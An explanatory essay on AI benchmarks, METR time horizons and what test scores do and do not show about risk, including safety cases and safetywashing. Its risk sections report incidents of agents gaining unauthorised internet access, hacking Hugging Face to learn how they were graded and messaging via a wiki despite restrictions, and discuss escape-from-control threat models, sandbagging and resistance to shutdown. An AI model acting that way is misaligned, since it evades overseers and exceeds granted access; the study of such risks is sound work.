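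Models from the same period therefore looked close to human experts on GDPval and almost useless on the freelance projects, though both tested paid work. The freelance projects were longer, with a median of about 11 hours, and often needed several kinds of file to fit together. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary documents, so models didn't have to work out what the client wanted. Both sets of scores are about a year old or more, and the 2.5% in particular doesn't indicate what models can do in December 2026.

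Trials of AI running a business show a similar contrast. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business that starts with $500. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the human baseline, one person who played once. That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small real shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Later models did better in the shop, but Anthropic had no human shopkeeper to compare them with.

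### METR's time horizon

METR also tries to express benchmark results in a unit that people use at work, the hour. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula like this:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and α sets how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number x into a probability. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, because the two logarithms cancel when t equals h.

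Suppose a model tries ten one-hour tasks, ten four-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, and completes eight, five and two of them. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), and a horizon of four hours fits the results exactly:

- one-hour tasks: 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%
- four-hour tasks: 4 / (4 + 4) = 50%
- 16-hour tasks: 4 / (4 + 16) = 20%

A four-hour task is one that takes a person four hours, and the model might finish it in ten minutes. Tasks shorter than the horizon aren't all safe to hand to the model. It fails a fifth of the one-hour tasks, and on the same curve it reaches 99% success only on tasks of about two and a half minutes.

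In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

### What has become harder to measure

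METR also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", partly because its tasks are too short for newer models. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and for many of them METR had guessed how long people would take instead of measuring it.

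Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having specialists make two attempts at each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Human performance is also becoming less useful as a ceiling, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

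Tasks that call for judgement are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes two that METR tried. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but measuring a time horizon in hours for such work would require agreement on what counts as success.

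Even on checkable tasks, the exact number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's original analysis ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

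### Horizons inside AI companies

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. For that to happen, the time horizons measured on the test tasks would also have to hold for ordinary work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so OpenAI's estimate must be about 12 minutes.

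Naam's method exaggerates the gap. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and METR did not measure it. METR's own figure in November was about the same, but it was for 50% success, and the horizon at 80% is always shorter. Real work may also include requests that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses.

The gap is smaller at 50% success. Agents completed 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours in OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the models and the ways of estimating task length probably differ, but a tenfold gap is still large.

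An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but on only 25% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. A manager at OpenAI would learn more from those two rates than from an average time horizon.

The time horizon has also been a poor guide to how much AI speeds people up. Lewis observes that while horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's trials went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of at most about 20%, with many caveats. When agents became popular, programmers changed how they work a great deal, but the horizon continued on its earlier trend.

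### Do benchmark scores have units?

People use the slope of a chart of benchmark scores over time to judge whether AI progress is speeding up or stalling. Lewis argues that this requires a scale on which each step represents an equal gain in ability, as each degree Celsius is an equal step in temperature. Most benchmarks have no such scale. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better.

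The slope depends on which items the test's makers chose. Suppose 150 of the Puzzle Test's 200 items were almost equally hard. A small improvement could let a model solve all of them, and its score would jump from 25% to 100%. If the makers had spread the difficulty evenly, the same improvement would have added a few points. The slope also depends on what the test counts. If a model makes each step of a long task correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of getting through 693. That improvement would add less than one point to the model's score on a benchmark of single steps, but would multiply its score on a benchmark of task length by ten.

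Composite indices don't remove the problem, since the size of their steps depends on the statistical curve that their makers assume.

A model's ability is probably not proportional to its time horizon, even though hours have a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. Lewis points out that if it were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept about a single update.

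Lewis suggests that the curve may be exponential because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, not because of how AI improves. On METR's original tasks, each extra 6 percentage points in a model's plain score corresponded to about one doubling of its horizon, so steady gains in score appear as exponential growth in hours. Lewis adds that task length depends on who does the task. On tasks from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired, so a 27-hour task might take three hours for someone who already knows the code.

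Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

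The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make the curve steeper and it falls below 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis suspects a related cause for the apparent acceleration in 2024, when models moved from METR's set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones that separates models more sharply. The evidence is suggestive, but it would also fit a real acceleration.

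Time horizons only partly answer the objection about units. "This model completes half of the tasks that take these people four hours" is a concrete claim that others can check, unlike "this model scores 62%". Because the doubling time is robust, forecasters can also reasonably use it to predict when models will complete longer tasks of the same kind. But a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as able, or able to do twice as much of a job. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative, because what people will pay for a better model at least shows what the improvement is worth to them.

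### Reliability and guessing

An employer also needs to know what a model does when it can't do the task. An "I don't know" causes less trouble than an invented answer, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers scores both as zero.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures hallucination with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall and reported a rate of 59% at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon was top of the overall index at the time, so a model can rank high with either a high or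 a low hallucination rate.

The 59% is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions Astra either got wrong or didn't answer, not as a share of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, for an accuracy of 60%, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4%. The first gives 236 wrong answers, so about 72% of its answers are right, compared with about 97% for the second, which gives 16 wrong answers.

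Whether a model should guess when it is unsure depends on how much harm a mistake does. On a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, it should always guess, even with a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong figure in a set of accounts does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should guess only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct.

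## Does a low score show that an AI system poses little risk?

An AI's weaknesses worry an employer, but other people find them reassuring. They reason from a test that people find easy and AI finds hard:

1. The best AI systems score low on a test of general intelligence.
2. So they lack general intelligence.
3. So AGI is far off.
4. So advanced AI is not a pressing danger.

When ARC Prize (2024) launched its first competition, it came close to arguing that low scores show low risk. It said that progress towards AGI had "stalled", because the top score on ARC-AGI-1 had risen only from 20% to 34% since the first results, and complained that regulators were considering restrictions "under the wrong assumption that AGI is imminent". ARC Prize never claimed that AI was harmless, but it treated distant AGI as a reason against regulation, which makes sense only if AGI is the main thing regulators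 should worry about.

ARC Prize also argued that language models memorise patterns of reasoning and reuse them in similar situations, that making the models bigger wouldn't change this, and that AGI would therefore need new ideas. This was partly right. Size alone had not taken models far beyond 34%, and the preview of o3 that did so wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. But a field that needs a new idea may get one soon, and in this case it took about six months.

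The argument came up again with ARC-AGI-3. In April 2026 Semafor presented the benchmark's games as a way to tell when AGI arrives, and reported that top models scored below 1%. If a high score is meant to be a warning, readers will naturally take a low one as reassurance. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% "terribly low" beside human scores of over 90%, and concluded that "we are still quite far from AGI". The human figure seems too high, since OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48%. Alberto also noted that, if the trend continued, AI would saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra did so about two months later, at least with its memory features turned on.

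The argument is most convincing about the danger that people will lose control of an AI system more capable than they are. To escape human control permanently, a system would have to obtain computers and money, foresee how people would try to stop it, and handle situations unlike anything in its training. A system that can't work out the rules of a simple game presumably couldn't do these things either. Some sceptics wrote in 2025 that only a system able to plan, learn and solve problems as people do could take over the world, and that no such system existed. This version of the argument doesn't depend on line 3, as long as it is only about today's systems.

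The full argument does need line 3, which is weak because, as with ARC-AGI-2, a low score is poor evidence of how long AI will go on lacking an ability. Line 4 also doesn't follow easily from line 3. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI is more than ten years away still gives it a 10% chance of coming sooner, and people prepare for disasters much less likely than that. A more basic problem is that line 4 assumes an AI has to be generally intelligent to be dangerous.

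### What low-scoring models could do in 2026

In the first half of 2026, models that scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 were already very capable in other areas. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in March, two months after an early version of it had gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this and three similar incidents with Claude models. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models. Because the models had been told they were in a simulation, the incidents are better evidence of what they could do than of what they tend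 to do. Still, anyone judging Opus 4.6 by its score on the games would have thought it far too limited to break into a real system.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case in mathematics. In July, when its score was 7.8%, it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. According to the conjecture, almost any network of points joined by lines has a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. For example, the loops around a cube's six faces use each of its 12 edges twice, because every edge borders two faces. The conjecture excludes networks with two parts joined by a single line, since no loop can cross that line and return without reusing it.

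According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the proof shows that eight loops are always enough. It is short and mostly combines methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that a reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on a problem. He expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If such a proof doesn't take general intelligence, as a sceptic could fairly argue, then a system without general intelligence can do things that defeated experts for decades, and some of those things could be harmful.

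One of two plausible explanations for the mismatch between these achievements and the scores is that the games test something different. When ARC Prize analysed the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, it most often found that a model correctly identified what an action did, such as rotating an object, but was wrong about how the game worked. The games come without instructions, whereas software comes with manuals and error messages, and models are trained on a vast number of similar programs. A model could therefore be very good at tasks whose rules are written down even if it is poor at discovering rules for itself.

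The other explanation is that the scores understated the models' ability. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once the harness let it keep its reasoning between moves. OpenAI also points out that the same model, running in Codex, beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after its training data ended. Both explanations are probably true in part. Either one undermines the argument that a low score shows little risk, the first because a model can be dangerous without the ability that the games measure, and the second because the models had more of that ability than the argument assumes.

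### Harms that need one strong skill

For some harms, a model needs only one strong skill, because a person can supply the rest. A criminal who uses a model to break into computers already has a motive, a target and a plan for getting paid, but lacks technical skill. If the model has that skill, its trouble with unfamiliar games does little to reduce the risk.

Companies already assess some skills separately for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards matched to those abilities. It reports that the model did not reach High for AI self-improvement. It gives the same three ratings to Terra and Luna, two cheaper models in the same family. A single score for general intelligence would hide the differences between these skills.

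Harms also differ in how reliable a system must be to cause them. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in a program in only 1% of its attempts. It looks almost useless on a test that allows one attempt, but an attacker can run it 300 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Other harms require consistent competence over a long period. Suppose a system trying to escape human control has to take 20 steps without anyone noticing, and has a 90% chance of going unnoticed at each. It will complete all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

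ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to the second kind, since it tests whether a system can explore, plan and recover in an unfamiliar setting. The argument from low scores therefore works best for a complete takeover, but there are lesser ways to lose control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent might manage that for a while with good programming skills and the access that the company's staff had given it. METR did most of this work before ARC-AGI-3 came out, and the best models at the time scored 0.5% or less on it.

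### What it takes to rule out a danger

When a model completes a task without having memorised the answer, we know it can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have misread the instructions, lost track of its earlier work or stopped early. A low score is therefore a lower bound on ability, but to rule out a danger we need an upper bound, which is much harder to get.

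The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture shows how much a model's performance can depend on the prompt. OpenAI's prompt told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The model took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. Many mathematicians have found that models respond to such problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them, instead of attempting them. A tester who asked once and got that response might have concluded that the model couldn't prove the conjecture.

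A model that scores zero on a test may still have some ability. For example, a model with a 7.6% chance of success on each of 38 tasks would still fail all of them about 5% of the time, because 0.924³⁸ ≈ 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a score of zero can't rule out a success rate of about one in 13. The score also doesn't measure ability on tasks unlike those 38.

In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a quick upper bound on what Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could do. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model tested by METR had completed, and METR reported that it couldn't set an upper bound without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In the tests, Mythos 5 sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions, and it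 chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR also drew on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. Its conclusion was a reasonable judgement from mixed evidence, but the test scores alone would not have supported it.

A low score is strong evidence against a danger only if testers tried hard to make the model succeed, by giving it good tools, many attempts and perhaps extra training on similar tasks. They should try at least as hard as someone who wanted to misuse the model would.

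The tasks should also be easier than causing the harm, and a model that can't do them should be unable to cause it. If causing some disaster would take months of independent research, a model that can't finish a two-week project can't cause it that way. A two-week project also gives earlier warning, because a model will probably manage it before it can do months of research. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't rule out hacking, because models could break into systems while failing nearly every game.

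Finally, the company has to leave a margin for progress between one assessment and the next. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, time horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months (2^(6/3.6)). If a harm required a horizon of 100 hours, a model measured at 30 hours would look far below that, but a successor could reach about 95 hours by an assessment six months later. The company may also need months to build safeguards, so it would have to start well before a model got that far. Puzzle scores are even less suited to setting a margin. Nobody could have calculated a safe one from the best ARC-AGI-3 score of 0.5%, which rose to at least 62.7% in six months.

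### Inability arguments in safety cases

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have begun to do something similar. One way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried, or if someone tried to make it. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. In its simplest form, it goes like this:

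1. To cause the harm, a model would have to be able to do a certain task.
2. This model can't do the task, even with strong elicitation.
3. So it can't cause the harm.

A low score suggests that an AI system poses little risk if causing harm requires the tested ability and the score shows that the model lacks it. This argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals or whether the safeguards work. But the first premise is false if the harm can be caused another way. The second is false if the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, or if the model recognised the test and did badly on purpose.

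Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a claim of this kind in its case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The others are mostly about how likely serious misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they get bigger.

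Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

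Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing matters because a safety case that relies on inability weakens as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is able to cause some catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it were able, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.15%. If a later model is 90% likely to have the ability and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.7%, which is 18 times as high. To keep the risk at 0.15%, the company would have to greatly improve its alignment training or its safeguards in the meantime. The reviewers doubted that either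 was strong enough to rely on.

The argument is already becoming harder to make for a different danger, that AI will automate AI research and speed it up faster than people can manage. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that this risk was low, but in May METR (2026) found that it had not supported the claim adequately. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk low, but less confidently, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. An inability argument needs a task that the model fails, and the company was running out of such tasks. In November METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

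### Does risk depend on power more than intelligence?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about AI catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with low scores. In a 2025 essay, they argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which changes the world gradually as people adopt it. They think the danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power it has to change things in the world. A mediocre model that controls a company's payments could do much more damage than a brilliant one that can only answer exam questions. People decide how much access to give a model, so they can limit the danger even if it is very capable.

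*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies this view to that year's events. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to exchange messages, despite restrictions on doing so. Many security professionals blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree, and argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

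Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore make companies liable for what their agents do, and put additional money into controlling agents before aligning them. They also want governments and companies to identify specific risks and build defences against each. They consider hacking urgent, because agents can do it without human help, and also mention biological and military risks. Their position is very different from the argument that low scores show little risk. They doubt that every rogue agent is a potential catastrophe, but they don't think anyone should wait for AGI before acting.

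Many people in AI safety see the same incidents as failures of alignment. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe this view, agents will learn to reason covertly, and losses of control will become more common and more damaging as agents become more capable. A related objection is that power and intelligence aren't separate. A capable hacker can gain access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did, so limiting a system's power becomes harder as its abilities grow. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, saying that control is unsolved and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

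They also now think they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which weakens the case for relying on human control. And they think they "underplayed the importance of jaggedness", the unevenness of a system's abilities, which led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. Anyone who judges danger from a general test can easily make the same mistake by expecting a system's abilities to improve together.

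Kapoor and Narayanan still think that dangerous behaviour will show itself early, while the harm is small. The 2026 incidents partly support this, since the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But people can only count the incidents they find, and a more competent agent would leave fewer traces. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the January incident with the early Opus 4.6 until August, when it was collecting records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, so such incidents seem to have been rare. Even so, Anthropic took seven months to notice that a model had got into someone else's systems, and a more capable model could do a lot of damage in that time.

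## Does a high score show that an AI system is dangerous?

In November 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 goes to organisations that apply for access to do defensive security or biomedical research. The two should score about the same on a reasoning test, even though they carry different risks.

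The risk from an AI system depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, the access that people have to it and that it has to the world, and the safeguards around it. An intelligence score is evidence only about what the system can do. A change in access alone can change the risk a lot. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the risk is highest when users talk to the model directly and can try to steer it, and much lower when they receive only a finished product, such as a repair for a software flaw.

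A weaker model can therefore be more dangerous than a stronger one. NIST, the US standards agency, describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the US models best at hacking got to step 28.5. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may get more use out of a weaker model that attempts an attack than out of a stronger one that refuses.

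### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which an agent can use to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. If so, people aren't justified in expecting a very intelligent AI to be wise and therefore kind, or in expecting it to be ruthless.

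The main objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that anyone who really understands that cruelty is wrong has a motive to avoid it. One reply is David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires.

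Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Even if this is irrational, as Parfit thought, the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his suffering to fall on Tuesdays.

This last reply depends partly on a narrow definition of intelligence, so someone who counts moral understanding as part of intelligence will not accept it. But the narrow definition is the useful one for thinking about risk, because skill at planning lets a system change the world whether or not we call the system fully rational. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist both in theory and as physical machines.

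The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though people often read more into it. Any hair colour can go with any native language, yet the two are correlated in the world's population. Similarly, intelligence and goals could be correlated in the AI systems that companies build, because the same companies train for both. Bostrom allows that we may be able to predict an agent's goals from what its designers intended, if they are competent enough to give it those goals.

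So a high score alone is not evidence of good or bad goals, but it does affect how much the goals matter. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal. For example, an agent will stop working towards its goal if it is switched off or its goal is changed, so it has a reason to prevent both. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons and act on them. If a system's goals are harmful, or just slightly different from what its developers intended, high ability makes the situation worse.

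### How far hazardous knowledge rises with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether ability and safety go together in 26 chat models. They ran a similar analysis on 27 base models, which have not had the later training in following instructions.

They began with 12 ordinary ability benchmarks, including the MMLU knowledge test and GSM8K's math problems. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the benchmarks on which the models differ most:

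capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. For the chat models, this one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores across all 12 benchmarks, much like the general factor in IQ discussed earlier.

Next, they compared the models' order on the capabilities score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models tie, the formula is:

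ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank first, second, third and fourth on ability, and second, first, third and fourth on safety. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0 (ignoring signs), so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means that abler models did worse on safety.

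| What counts as safe | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Behaving well in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
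| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.)

Ren and colleagues note that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The first three "safety" tests correlate with general ability about as strongly as these two maths sections do with each other. A company could train a bigger model, get higher scores on those tests and announce that it had made AI safer. The researchers call this safetywashing, and they concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were open to it.

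The last two rows are the most relevant to danger. In 2024, a high general score was good evidence that a model also knew things useful for making weapons, or at least could answer questions about them. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves when harmful conduct would help it in a game. More capable models did better on ETHICS but worse on MACHIAVELLI.

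There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The models differed enormously in size, as in Desai and colleagues' sample, and that alone can make scores on different tests rise together. Among today's strongest models, which are much closer together, a general score would probably be less useful for predicting which one has more knowledge of dangerous biology. The WMDP questions also resemble several of the ability benchmarks in form. With only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.39, such as the one for human-written jailbreaks, could easily be due to chance.

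Some later evidence supports the same conclusion. For example, Desai and colleagues found that the bias test BBQ ranks models much as reasoning tests do. Ren and colleagues had earlier found the same for the BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer (a correlation of 0.77), but not for the ambiguous ones (−0.37).

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a more recent example of hazardous ability developing alongside general ability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. But a general score would have understated this skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the model as strong at everything and "strikingly capable" at computer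 security.

### Removing the hacking material

If dangerous skills come partly from particular training material, developers may be able to remove them and keep the rest. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

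| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The released model still scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). So hacking ability and coding ability can vary somewhat independently, and two models with the same general score may differ in how well they hack.

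The cuts had only a small effect, however. Without them, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next, and they reduced that gain by fewer than ten points, about a sixth. The cuts look more useful when measured by failures, because the model failed on 19% of tasks with them and 9.5% without them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at understanding software and carrying out long plans will probably also get better at breaking software, whether or not it has read about attacks.

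Leaving the material out of the training data makes more sense for an open-weight model than for one that stays on a company's servers, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Users can also train the model further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out. But an attacker has little reason to do that as long as DeepSeek's open model scores higher on the same test.

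### From a virology test to the laboratory

Biology offers the clearest comparison between what a model knows and what people can do with its help. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which touch on skills that could be misused but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, uses only the 107 questions that don't require images. Human experts scored 21.1% on these, and the report places Beam among the best models on the test.

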